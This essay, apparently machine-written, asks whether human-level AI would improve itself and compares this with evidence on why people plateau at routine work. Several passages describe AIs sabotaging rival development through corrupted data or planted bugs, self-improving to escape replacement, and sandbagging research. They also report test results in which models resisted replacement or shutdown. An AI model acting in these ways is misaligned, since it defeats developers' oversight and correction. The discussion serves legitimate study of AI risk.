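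Small doubts add up, though. If each new version has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the goals of the one before, the original goals have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds and about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. An AI that would accept one such gamble might still refuse recursive self-improvement, which involves a long series of them.

### Would AIs see the danger and act on it?

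Salib's second claim depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with their own goals. Some of the six possible orders lead to the same behaviour.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves itself, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
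| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Seeing the risk, then the other two in either order | Holds back until it has all three | Low |
| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib ranks seeing the risk as the easiest ability, followed by self-improvement and then alignment, and he expects the easiest to come first. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement also requires expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Human abilities fit the same ranking, since most people understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can improve on the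 best AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that the more alarming orderings are likely only if alignment is easier than it looks. In most of those cases, people would probably solve alignment too, and could align AI with human goals before any AI took off by itself.

The weak point in Salib's argument is the step from seeing a risk to acting on it. He supports his ranking by noting that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could readily explain the arguments for AI risk. But the ability to explain an argument doesn't show that a model would act on it. Human behavior is also a problem for his argument, because many AI researchers continue their work despite thinking it could end in catastrophe.

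Salib attributes much of this to an arms race, in which each laboratory continues because it expects its rivals to. His third claim is that AIs could avoid such a race. They might show each other their code, so that each could check what the others planned. Exact copies could predict one another by examining themselves. The first AI able to improve itself would have nobody to coordinate with. He suggests that such AIs might also stop people from building better ones, by corrupting data or putting bugs in the code. They would have a motive that people lack, because developers tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive.

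This is the most speculative of the three claims. An AI can't reveal its goals by showing another AI its code if those goals are in weights that neither can read. The number of AIs would not stay small for long either, since several companies build models of similar ability, and Salib accepts that cooperation could break down as more arrive.

### Ways round the danger

Critics of Salib's argument point out that many improvements don't involve a successor with new goals. An AI could learn more about the world, write itself better tools, run on faster chips, or make copies of itself. Knowledge and tools can usually improve without much risk to goals, just as a person who learns statistics or buys a faster computer doesn't worry that their values will change. The danger is greatest with new training of the weights.

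Salib anticipates some of this. He accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement, but thinks that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. An AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself* gains nothing from a copy with the same selfish goal. It could reduce that problem by deleting each copy when it finished its task and forbidding copies of copies. Such safe changes would probably bring more than the small gains a defender of Salib might expect, because a thousand temporary copies of a good researcher could get a lot done.

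Another reply is that Salib's argument may apply least to AIs with simple goals. An AI that only counts paper clips might find it easy to check that a successor shares its goal, because that goal can be stated in one line. An AI with something like human values would have far more to check and might hesitate for much longer before improving itself. If so, the AIs we would most like to see succeed would fall behind. Salib's point about misgeneralisation weakens this reply, since training on a simple reward can still produce complicated goals. The reply would hold for an AI whose real goals were simple and which knew what they were.

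Some systems might also go ahead without checking anything. If ninety-nine AIs decline to improve themselves and one doesn't, that one becomes the most capable, so the caution of the others makes little difference. Going ahead can even be reasonable. Suppose an AI expects its developers to replace it within a year with a model whose goals are unrelated to its own. Building its own successor, with a 70 per cent chance of sharing its goals, then seems worth the risk. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is also a reason for them to take risks with self-improvement.

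### What models do in tests

Researchers have begun to test how language models respond to proposed changes. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models released between 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it out in test conversations, then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. In one third of the runs the goal was a better version of the model, in another third it was a happier version, and in the rest there was no set goal. Each model did three runs under each condition, for a total of 54, and a run normally ended after 20 rounds if the model hadn't stopped by then.

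Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. Opus described further changes without evidence of a problem as "dishonest". OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov manually extended another of its runs, and GPT-4o was still adding material after 101 rounds. xAI's Grok-4 stopped when it had no goal or a goal of happiness, but not when its task was to improve. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of goal.

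These results don't fit well with the idea that any capable system will keep trying to improve itself. The newer Claude models were less persistent than the older GPT-4o, which seems to have kept going more because it couldn't tell when a job was finished than out of ambition. In the 18 runs without a goal, the models still wrote 134 prompts in total, but Stroganov had put them in a loop where almost every tool was for rewriting prompts, so they would probably have written some even without a spontaneous interest in self-modification. They were also changing only a page of text and had no access to their weights.

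In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied resistance to change in five models with publicly available weights. They trained each version of a model to give a different answer when asked what "I" refers to: its weights, the process now running, a family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version contained no wishes or value judgements. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who planned to delete or replace one of these things, and asked the model whether it approved.

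The versions mostly defended whatever they had learned to identify with. Those that identified with their weights rejected the replacement of those weights more often than the original models did, by 45 percentage points. The rise was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process and 8 for those that identified with the goal. Of the 20 changes in the versions' attitude to everything else, 14 were towards acceptance, so they did not become more resistant in general. The versions that identified with their weights approved of their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical deployment took over, against 18 per cent if the replacement was unrelated. In a further experiment, models that controlled a successor tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

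If this carries over to real decisions, a model's attitude to self-modification depends partly on how its training describes the model, which developers can influence. It may well not carry over, because the models were choosing between labelled options in a made-up situation, and their answers had no consequences. Hao and Ho also specified that the planned changes would not affect how well the model did its work. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of identity, but it removed the performance gain that Omohundro's argument depends on. A model that refuses to have its weights replaced for no benefit might accept a replacement that made it better at its task.

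### When somebody else gives the order

In most of Stroganov's runs, the models had instructions to change themselves. This is closer to how AI companies work than a machine deciding for itself what to become. Developers can tell a model to write training code for its successor, and they already give models a lot of this work. Similarly, an employer can ask an accountant to help install software that will take over half her job. Her opinion of the software matters only if she refuses or does the work badly.

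Most of Omohundro's conditions are unnecessary when a developer tells a model to help build a better one. The model doesn't have to notice that it could change itself or decide that the change is worthwhile, because the developer has already done both. It also needs no lasting goal, since a model that aims only to finish its current task will still do the work.

Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level without any AI wanting it, for example by running millions of human-level systems together. He also warns that people might improve AI with narrow AI tools that have no awareness of having goals. He doesn't count this as self-improvement, because he is answering an argument about systems that pursue goals of their own. On the broader definition, which includes helping to train a successor, much of the self-improvement people worry about could happen even if he is right about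 what AIs would choose.

A system's motives matter when they conflict with its instructions. A model that objected to its successor could refuse to help build it, which developers would notice at once. It could also do the research slightly badly, which would be much harder to detect because most research ideas fail anyway.

The opposite conflict arises when a model wants to improve itself and its developers forbid it. Omohundro thought that barriers would fail against a sufficiently intelligent system, which would treat them as another problem to solve. If it couldn't edit its own code, it might build another program to do the computation it wanted. He may be right about a machine far more intelligent than the people guarding it. But a human-level AI would face people about as intelligent as itself, who also control the computers it would need for training.

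## How people improve at routine work, and where they stop

The objection to the self-improvement argument rests on the claim that people do the same work for years without getting much better at it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1890s, mostly on ordinary workers and professionals, so the comparison is with an AI that matches a competent typist or family doctor rather than a leading AI researcher. The claim is partly right. Nearly everyone improves quickly at first, but further improvement depends on the job and on whether people do anything besides the job to get better.

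### The learning curve

When people repeat a task, the time they need usually falls roughly like this:

$$T = a\,n^{-b}$$

Here $T$ is the time the $n$th repetition takes, $a$ is the time the first one took, and $b$ is larger for people who learn faster. Psychologists call this the power law of practice. Doubling $n$ multiplies $T$ by $2^{-b}$, so each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage.

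Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes over her first invoice and $b$ is 0.32, which makes the saving about 20 per cent per doubling. (The numbers are invented.)

| Invoices entered so far | Time for the latest one | Saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 seconds | |
| 2 | 480 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 4 | 384 seconds | 96 seconds |
| 8 | 307 seconds | 77 seconds |
| 1,024 | 64 seconds | 16 seconds |
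| 2,048 | 52 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 16,384 | 26 seconds | 7 seconds |

At 1,000 invoices a month, she cuts about nine minutes from the original ten in her first month and another 13 seconds in her second. The last doubling in the table takes eight months and saves 7 seconds. Her supervisor would probably think she had stopped improving, although she is still following the same curve. Some experienced workers who seem to have stagnated may also still be improving this slowly. One way to check is to plot the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the number of repetitions. The power law gives a straight line on this plot, and the times of someone who has stopped improving will drift above it.

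The formula can't be exactly right, since it implies that with enough practice an invoice would take no time. Researchers often add a floor $A$, so that $T = A + Bn^{-C}$ and only the time above the floor shrinks by a fixed percentage each time practice doubles. Some prefer an exponential curve. As *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains, a learner on an exponential curve closes the same share of the remaining gap on every trial, say 20 per cent, whereas on a power curve that share keeps shrinking. At 20 per cent a trial, the learner has closed 99 per cent of the gap after 21 trials, and further repetition barely helps. On a power curve, someone with years of experience still makes small gains.

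Practice gains can also be largely specific to the items practised. In *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading, Spelling, and Math Learning Skill*, 137 children repeated a timed task on the same set of items 20 times. After the researchers dropped twelve children whose times fitted the curve badly, the fitted time for the rest fell by about 63 per cent over the 20 repetitions. When the children then got a set with new items, they lost about three-quarters of what they had gained.

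### When a skill becomes automatic

*A Deliberate Practice Account of Typing Proficiency in Everyday Typists* (Keith and Ericsson, 2007) describes the traditional account of how a skill develops. A beginner thinks about every step, works slowly and makes many mistakes. With practice, the steps join into longer sequences and the person makes fewer mistakes. Eventually they can do the task with hardly any attention. A skilled typist, for example, reads ahead and moves her fingers towards keys she won't press for another moment. If an experimenter hides the text ahead, her speed drops almost to a novice's.

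Ericsson (2006) estimates that people often reach an acceptable level at everyday activities such as typing, driving and tennis in under 50 hours. After that the skill becomes automatic, and he argues that they can no longer control how they perform it. They can then stop improving, because it is hard to correct something you no longer notice yourself doing. A driver who has braked too late at every corner for twenty years may not know it, and she has little reason to find out because she gets home safely.

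Under traditional theories of skill, though, speed can keep rising indefinitely after a skill becomes automatic, by smaller and smaller amounts. So the disagreement is over whether an experienced worker who just carries on working is still improving slowly or not at all.

The best-known early evidence for a plateau, a stretch of continued practice with no improvement, comes from telegraph operators, who had to understand Morse code by ear. William Lowe Bryan, a professor at Indiana University, and Noble Harter, who drew on his own experience of telegraphy, published *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* in 1897. Harter questioned 37 operators at a railway and at Western Union. Seven were recognised experts, 22 were average, and eight had barely enough skill to keep their jobs. Bryan and Harter also charted learners' speed at receiving messages, which rose,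 stayed flat for weeks, and then rose again.

*Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899) described an occupation as a hierarchy of habits. On the usual reading of its learning curves, a telegraph operator who decodes one letter at a time gets faster until he reaches the limit of that method. His speed then plateaus until he begins to hear larger patterns, such as whole words. If this is right, more practice with the old method would not have helped him much, except perhaps by making the letters automatic enough to free his attention for words.

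But the plateaus may not be real. Charles Watson (2002), of the same university, admired the data but wrote in a mailing-list post that, statistically, the plateaus seem "to be more in the eye of the beholder". Any learner's scores vary from week to week, and a few weeks of ordinary variation can look like a plateau to someone who expects one.

### Ericsson's explanation, and a test on typists

In 1993, Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that deliberate practice is different from experience. Keith and Ericsson summarise deliberate practice as effortful work on a well-defined task of suitable difficulty, with informative feedback and the explicit goal of getting better. A pianist is practising deliberately when she repeats the two bars she keeps getting wrong. If she plays her favourite pieces to friends every evening for ten years, she may not get any better, despite all that experience.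 In a study of insurance agents that Keith and Ericsson cite, agents who regularly did things like mentally rehearsing difficult conversations with clients performed better, while years in the job made no difference.

Typing is a good test because so many people do it for years without trying to improve. Keith and Ericsson tested 60 university students who had used a keyboard for 11 years on average. Each student did twelve copying tasks without a backspace key, some with ordinary text and some with nonsense such as random letters. The score was net words per minute, with five characters counted as a word and one word deducted for each error. A student who typed 500 characters in two minutes with 10 errors would score 45. The students averaged 33 on ordinary text, which is modest after 11 years.

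In an interview of about an hour, the students estimated how much they had typed in their lives, rated how much they cared about typing fast, and described any typing class they had taken. At first 46 of the 60 said they had taken one, but many of these turned out to be general computer classes, so Keith and Ericsson counted only 34.

Experience helped a little. Students who had typed more in their lives were faster on ordinary text, but not reliably faster on nonsense. Keith and Ericsson suggest that experience may have made them quicker at reading the words rather than at typing. Neither finger speed nor a test of perceptual speed predicted their scores.

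Caring about speed had a much larger effect, but only among students who had taken a class. For them, a rating one standard deviation higher went with typing about 7 words a minute faster on ordinary text. For the others, the difference was about 1.5 words a minute, too small to distinguish from chance. Taking a class had no significant effect by itself. This looks like good evidence for Ericsson, since the fastest typists had learned a proper technique and kept pushing themselves to use it quickly.

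This evidence is weaker than it looks. Keith and Ericsson measured each student only once, so they can't tell whether caring about speed made students fast or being fast made them care. The students who cared more had also typed more. And a student who types quickly to finish her homework isn't practising in Ericsson's original sense, as Keith and Ericsson acknowledge.

More recent work finds a larger role for ordinary use. *Typing expertise in a large student population* (2022), an online study of 1,301 students with a preregistered analysis plan, attributes most present-day typing skill to sustained, unstructured use of keyboards. It also questions whether the usual sharp line between novices and experts fits today's students. So people can get fairly good at typing just by typing, though it doesn't follow that they get as good as they could.

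### Doctors

The evidence on doctors seems much worse for experience. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, collected 59 articles that compared doctors' age or years in practice with their knowledge or quality of care. These contained 62 separate evaluations:

| Result as years in practice increased | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 13 |
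| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No association | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no difference on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

All twelve studies that tested knowledge found that more experienced doctors knew less. In one survey about heart attacks, doctors under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited.

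A doctor who knows less about new treatments hasn't necessarily become worse at the job, however. Most of these studies compared older and younger doctors at a single time, so an older doctor could score badly because she trained before a treatment existed, even though she might be better than she was at 30. Choudhry and colleagues also defined experience as years since training rather than the number of patients treated for a particular condition, and a surgeon's hundredth hip replacement may well go better than her tenth. They counted results instead of combining effect sizes, so a tiny decline counted as much as a large one.

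The evidence is thinner for deaths, the outcome that matters most. The strongest study they found covered 39,007 hospital patients with heart attacks. After adjustment for the patient's condition, the hospital and the number of patients the doctor saw, mortality was 0.5 per cent higher for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27, so the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In another study, of 454 doctors, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care.

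I don't think all of this is a plateau in skill, because medicine keeps changing and the doctors who fall behind are mainly failing to replace old knowledge. Keith and Ericsson point out that surgery is one of the exceptions, where more experienced surgeons tend to perform better. They think this is because surgeons usually find out at once whether an operation has worked.

### Psychotherapists

Studies that follow the same people over time avoid the problem of comparing generations. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used 18 years of records from a university counselling centre, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. The records followed each therapist for nearly five years on average. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life.

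The therapists' patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as patients in clinical trials. But the figure fell by 0.012 for each year of a therapist's experience, a tiny decline equivalent to one fewer successful outcome a year for every 148 patients. The decline remained when Goldberg and colleagues allowed for how ill the patients were, how long treatment lasted, the therapists' caseloads, and how much experience they had before the study began. Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients past the second session.

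Goldberg and colleagues also report that 39 per cent of the therapists improved. That figure is hard to interpret because half the therapists had seen 19 patients or fewer, and with so few patients, a therapist who never changed would still show an upward trend about half the time. Their statistical model does indicate that therapists really differed in how they changed, but these differences explained almost none of the variation in patients' outcomes.

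The study is awkward for a simple theory of feedback because the therapists could see their patients' scores throughout and use them however they liked, and apparently that wasn't enough. From the scores, a therapist could see that a patient was getting no better, but not why or what else to try. Therapists may also have felt no need to look for answers. Goldberg and colleagues mention a survey of more than 4,000 therapists in which most felt they had developed over their careers.

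FORRT's replication database lists a 2022 replication of *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* that largely found no association between experience and outcome. So therapists probably stay about the same, and the slight decline may not hold generally. In a separate 2016 study with a clearer system of informative feedback, therapists did seem to improve with experience.

### Teachers

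Research on teachers shows how easily a research method can create an apparent plateau. Economists usually judge a teacher by how much her pupils' test scores exceed what their earlier scores predicted. Using data from Texas, Steven Rivkin, Eric Hanushek and John Kain found in 2005 that teachers improve in their first few years and gain little afterwards. This was the standard view for a long time.

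A teacher gains one year of experience with every calendar year, so if her pupils' scores rise over a decade, she may have improved, or the tests or the curriculum may have changed. Some researchers separated the effect of experience from the effect of such changes by assuming that teachers stop improving after a certain number of years. Any later change in an experienced teacher's results must then have another cause. If experienced teachers do keep improving, this assumption understates the gains from experience. John Papay and Matthew Kraft tried other assumptions in 2015. They also found that teachers improve fastest at the start, but that they continue to improve later in their careers.

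Where a teacher works seems to matter as well. In 2014, Kraft and Papay compared schools by how supportive they were, for example in whether colleagues worked together and whether the head teacher kept order. Over ten years, teachers in schools at the 75th percentile of support improved 38 per cent more than those in schools at the 25th. This suggests that the same amount of experience can produce quite different gains, though supportive schools may attract teachers who would have improved anyway.

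### How much does deliberate practice explain?

Well-designed practice plausibly helps people more than routine work does, but Ericsson made much stronger claims. In a critical review, Hambrick and colleagues (2020) quote the 1993 paper's claims that expert performance requires high levels of deliberate practice, and that the theory can explain why such performance is rare without assuming that innate talent is rare.

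Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this in 2014 by combining 88 studies. They calculated how much of the variation in people's performance went with differences in the amount of deliberate practice they had done:

| Field | Share of variance in performance |
|---|---|
| Games | 26 per cent |
| Music | 21 per cent |
| Sports | 18 per cent |
| Education | 4 per cent |
| Professions | Less than 1 per cent |

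This is far too little for practice to be almost the only factor. But a share of variance describes differences between people, and doesn't directly measure how much one person would gain by practising. If every violinist in a class practised for four hours a day, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have played without it.

Ericsson replied that much of what Macnamara and her colleagues had counted wasn't deliberate practice. He had originally meant solitary practice that a qualified teacher designs for an individual student, which is common in classical music, rare in sport and even rarer in offices. His objection has some merit, since counting useless activities would dilute the effect. However, his own typing study had counted an ordinary class and a wish to type fast as deliberate practice, and a theory is hard to test if its definition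 changes to suit the results.

In 2019, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the 1993 violin study with a double-blind procedure. Practice still had a substantial effect, though a much smaller one than in the original. Teacher-designed practice, measured separately, explained no more of the differences between violinists than practising alone did. This is a problem for the strict definition of deliberate practice, because music is the field where it should work best.

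Only the figure for professions bears on routine work, and it is probably the least informative. A manager's or doctor's performance is hard to score, as is the number of hours she spent practising, and errors in either measurement push the share of variance explained by practice towards zero. Trials are better evidence, and they show that care tends to improve when health professionals regularly receive records of how their work compares with a standard. The improvement tends to be larger if the records come from a supervisor or respected colleague, arrive often, and include a specific goal and a plan for reaching it. It also tends to be larger for people who were doing badly to begin with. The therapists in Goldberg's study had the records, but the centre left goals and plans up to them.

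### Which of these conditions an AI would share

Once people can do a job acceptably, experience alone often does little to improve their performance. Feedback and designed practice sometimes help them start improving again. Only some of the reasons people stop improving would apply to an AI at the level of a competent worker.

An agent with frozen weights doesn't get better with practice unless its scaffolding saves something from the work or a developer trains the model on it. In that respect it is worse off than the clerk, who speeds up whether she means to or not. But the agent can work fluently and still examine its method, because its standing instructions are stored as text that it can read and change as easily after a million invoices as after ten. Habits stored in its weights, however, may be as hard for it to inspect as late braking is for the driver.

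The knowledge in the agent's weights dates from its training, much as the doctor's dates from medical school, so both have to look up whatever has changed since. The agent also depends on feedback, as people do. If an accountant corrects the wrong entries at the end of the year without telling anyone, neither the clerk nor the agent learns which ones they were.

Designed practice should be easier to arrange for a machine than for a person. The students who took a typing class benefited only if they also cared about speed, and even a keen student gets tired. A developer can give a model a million exercises on the cases it gets wrong, and the training algorithm will adjust the weights regardless of motivation. This works best where a program can mark the answers, as it can for arithmetic on an invoice. It is much harder for therapy, where a low score doesn't show what the therapist should have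 done.

Even there, an AI would have one large advantage, because its copies could pool their results. Suppose that a new way of running sessions would raise the average patient's improvement by a tenth of a standard deviation, from 0.94 to 1.04. Patients vary so much that a test would need roughly 3,800 of them, half treated each way, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The average therapist at the counselling centre had 39 patients in the data, so she could have found the better method without ever knowing it was better. Copies of one AI treating the same patients could have used the results of all 6,591.

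## Why people leave better methods unused

A therapist with 39 patients can't tell which of two similar methods works better. But people also keep using a worse method when the better one is in the manual or could be found in a morning of testing. The routine-work objection to the self-improvement argument is based on cases like these.

The objection is based on people, the only general intelligences anyone has observed. They repeat the same tasks thousands of times and would be glad to finish sooner. Many improvements would take only a checklist, a keyboard shortcut or a different order of steps, with no change to their brains. Yet a clerk who has entered invoices for ten years probably still enters them much as she did after the first few months. If general intelligence led naturally to self-improvement, it should do so here, where improvement takes the least effort. On this view, a machine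 about as intelligent as a person will probably do its job and leave its methods alone.

The objection assumes a machine that matches an ordinary competent worker. The fact that software is easier to edit than a brain doesn't answer it, because a checklist is easy to edit too. But the objection generalizes from one species, and whether it applies to machines depends on why people leave better methods unused. Some of the reasons might apply to any mind with limited time and attention. Others may arise because each person works separately, gets tired and has a boss.

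### Two days without the usual train

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used the strike to test whether commuters had already found their best route. Transport for London gave them its journey records for four weeks around the strike. Most passengers paid with a uniquely numbered rechargeable card, so the economists could follow each card from day to day. They kept 18,113 cards whose holders travelled every normal working morning and on at least one strike day.

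Every route was open again on 7 February, so anyone who kept a new route presumably preferred it to their old one, and could have found it earlier.

Before the strike, 6,946 of the commuters had made exactly the same journey every morning. Those who travelled differently during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different journey on 14 February. This comparison may exaggerate the strike's effect, since people who try another route during a strike may be more willing to switch anyway. Comparing people whose usual station closed with everyone else gives a difference of 2.6 points. Larcom and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the lower one misses commuters who had to reroute when a station where they change trains closed. On either figure, most people went back to their old route. The data end a week after the strike, too soon to show how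 many of the switches lasted.

After the strike, commuters who had travelled differently during it saved about 20 seconds more per trip than the others, on an average journey of 32 minutes. If the whole difference came from the roughly 5 per cent who switched routes, they saved nearly seven minutes each on average. That is a large saving to have overlooked, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the 20 seconds.

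A commuter might reasonably stop looking for a better route if looking costs too much. In the standard theory of search, trying a new option is worthwhile as long as

$$c < \int_z^\infty (x - z)\,dF(x)$$

Here $c$ is what the commuter gives up to try the new route, $z$ is the value of the current route, $x$ is the value of the new one, and $F$ describes how likely each value of $x$ is. The right-hand side is the average gain, with a worse route counted as zero because the commuter can go back to the old one the next day.

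Larcom and colleagues estimated the average gain at 40 seconds a day for four years. They valued this at about £380, using an earlier estimate of how much people dislike commuting. If commuters were searching sensibly, they would have to mind one morning on an unfamiliar route more than losing £380, which is hard to believe. The figure is probably too high, because the total time saved is only about 11 hours, which values an hour at about £34, roughly twice what an average Londoner took home for an hour's work. But even half of £380 would be a lot for the trouble of one experimental journey.

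The calculation also assumes that commuters knew how much they stood to gain on average. They may have been too pessimistic, partly because the Underground map shows the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them. Switching to new routes was generally more common among commuters in areas where the distortion is worse. Free online journey planners could have corrected the map's mistakes, but a commuter has to suspect a mistake before she looks. In the abstract of the journal version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) say that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behaviour, so search costs may still be part of the explanation.

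The strike was probably worth it for these commuters. Those who had to change route lost 4.5 minutes per trip, or 18 minutes over two days of travel there and back. By saving 40 seconds a day afterwards, they would on average have recovered that time in 27 working days. But few people choose to put up with two days of slower trips to look for a better route.

### What the seaweed farmers didn't weigh

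A commuter knows that other routes exist and how long her own takes. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied people who didn't keep track of the thing they needed to change. Seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them about five weeks later. The surveyed farmers had been doing this for 18 years on average, with many harvests a year.

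Nearly all of the 489 farmers could say how far apart they set their lines. But 86 per cent couldn't say how big their pods were, and about as many wouldn't guess what size was best.

The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. Of these, 65 cut their pods as usual, and the research team sorted the pods into small, medium and large before planting each size on separate lines. The other 52 farmers planted pods from a wider range of set weights. The farmers helped with or watched the planting and weighing, so they could see all the raw results.

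Pod size made a large difference. The typical farmer in the sorting trial could expect about 7 per cent more income by always using the best of the sizes he was already cutting by accident. In the trial with the wider range of sizes, the expected gain was 38 per cent. Hanna and colleagues predicted these gains from the trial yields and didn't measure anyone's later income, so the figures are only suggestive. The farmers did keep track of the spacing between pods, and most already used the better of the two distances tested.

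Taking part in the trial had no clear effect on what farmers did next. The research team then gave each farmer a one-page summary of his own results, broken down by pod size. Two months later, the trial and summary together had raised the share of farmers who reported changing a technique by 16 percentage points, from the roughly 11 per cent who would otherwise have done so. Their pods were about 7 grams heavier, on a starting average of 106 grams. The increase in weight is statistically weak by itself, but the contrast with the period before the summary is clear.

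People do not always learn when they have enough data. The farmers ran a sort of experiment every season by cutting pods of all sizes, but they could not learn anything from it because they never recorded which sizes went where.

Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which paying attention has a cost. In a simplified version, a farmer keeps track of something only if

$$\pi g > e$$

where $\pi$ is how likely he thinks it is to matter, $g$ is what he would gain if it did, and $e$ is the cost of keeping track. Suppose that weighing pods costs him $20 worth of effort a season, that it would in fact earn him another $500, and that he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that size matters. (The numbers are invented.) He expects a gain of $10, so he doesn't weigh them. And because he doesn't weigh them, nothing ever happens to change his mind about the 2 per cent.

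The farmer in the model makes the best choice he can, given what he believes, and still loses $480 a season for as long as he farms. The argument doesn't depend on his being human. A machine that can't attend to everything and starts with a wrong belief about what matters could stay wrong in the same way. Unnoticed variables therefore support the routine-work objection better than commuters' reluctance to switch from their usual train does.

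### The quickest way today

Office workers often know of a faster method, and may even have had training in it, but still don't use it. Carroll and Rosson (1987), in *Paradox of the Active User*, gave two reasons why people learn so little about the software they use. The "production paradox" is that people want to get their work done, so they won't stop to learn things that would help them do it faster. The "assimilation paradox" is that people understand a new program through what they already know, which helps them start but can mislead them. Someone who thinks of a word processor as a typewriter may never look for the command that numbers the pages.

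In 2004, Wai-Tat Fu and Wayne Gray described an experienced architect who had moved from paper to a computer drafting program but kept the sequence of steps he had used with a pencil. The program offered quicker ways to do the same work. Fu and Gray called this "stable suboptimal performance" and argued that people favour methods made up of small steps with a visible result after each one, even when another method is more efficient overall. Typists who have learned to touch-type sometimes go back to looking at their hands once the training is over and they have real documents to produce.

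Someone might leave a better method unused for years because it is slower the first time. Suppose an architect has to renumber 40 drawings every month. By hand, this takes 15 seconds a drawing, or 10 minutes in total. Writing a script to do it would take 25 minutes the first month, and running it would take one minute in each later month. By the third month, the script would have taken 27 minutes in total, compared with 30 by hand. But in any month when she hasn't yet written the script, she can finish that month's drawings 15 minutes sooner by hand. If she decides each month based on that month's deadline, she will never write the script.

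An AI agent whose goal ends with the current task would make the same choice, unless its instructions or training led it to consider next month.

### Too busy to improve

Managers can make this worse. In 2001, Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study organisations at MIT, described a pattern they call the capability trap. When output falls short, a manager can press people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder raises output immediately, while improving the process takes time away from production and raises output only later, if at all. So managers under pressure tend to choose harder work, and people find the extra hours by skipping maintenance, training and experiments.

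Suppose a team works 40 hours a week and spends four of them maintaining its tools and procedures. At one case an hour, it completes 36 cases a week. If it stops doing maintenance, it completes 40, which at first looks like an improvement. But without maintenance the work gets 1 per cent slower every week, and by the eleventh week the team completes fewer than 36 cases. It now spends all 40 hours on cases, with a worse process and no time left to repair it.

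Repenning and Sterman used case studies of companies, not controlled experiments, so their work doesn't show how common the trap is. They also say that a manager who sees a struggling team tends to conclude that its members aren't trying hard enough, when the cause is the way the work is organised. Someone who raises the routine-work objection, concluding from an overworked clerk's habits that general intelligence doesn't lead to improvement, may be making a similar mistake.

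### When looking for a better method pays

Sometimes people are right to leave their methods alone. Looking for a better one pays, on average, if

$$p \times h \times n > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of finding an improvement, $h$ is the number of hours it would save each worker, $n$ is the number of workers who would use it, and $c$ is the cost of the search in hours.

Suppose a clerk spends an hour a day on a task, and a better method would save 5 per cent of that time. She would save 10 hours over 200 working days. If the chance of finding the method is one half, the expected saving is 5 hours, so a 20-hour search isn't worth her time, however intelligent she is. If 1,000 copies of an AI did the same task, the expected saving would be 5,000 hours for the same 20-hour search.

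This answers the simplest form of the objection well, but it only partly explains why people leave better methods unused. Five clerks who could share a method would expect to save 25 hours, so even a small office should do the search. So should a single clerk who stays in the job for more than four years. Plenty of clerks stay longer than that, so something else must be stopping them.

Part of the answer is that the inequality leaves out the cost of learning the new method. If each worker needs $a$ hours to learn it, the condition becomes

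$$p \times n \times (h - a) > c$$

Suppose people need 8 hours to learn the method and get used to it, while each copy of an AI needs only a changed line in its standing instructions.

| Who would use the method | Hours to learn it, each | Expected saving in the first year | Worth a 20-hour search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clerk | 0 | 5 hours | No |
| 5 clerks | 0 | 25 hours | Yes |
| 5 clerks | 8 | 5 hours | No |
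| 1,000 clerks | 8 | 1,000 hours | Yes |
| 1,000 copies of an AI | 0 | 5,000 hours | Yes |

If the method took 12 hours to learn, the search for it wouldn't be worthwhile in the first year, however many clerks used it, because each would spend 2 hours more on learning the method than it saved. Touch-typing is similar. Textbooks have taught it for over a century, so nobody needs to search for it, but every typist has to type slowly for weeks while learning.

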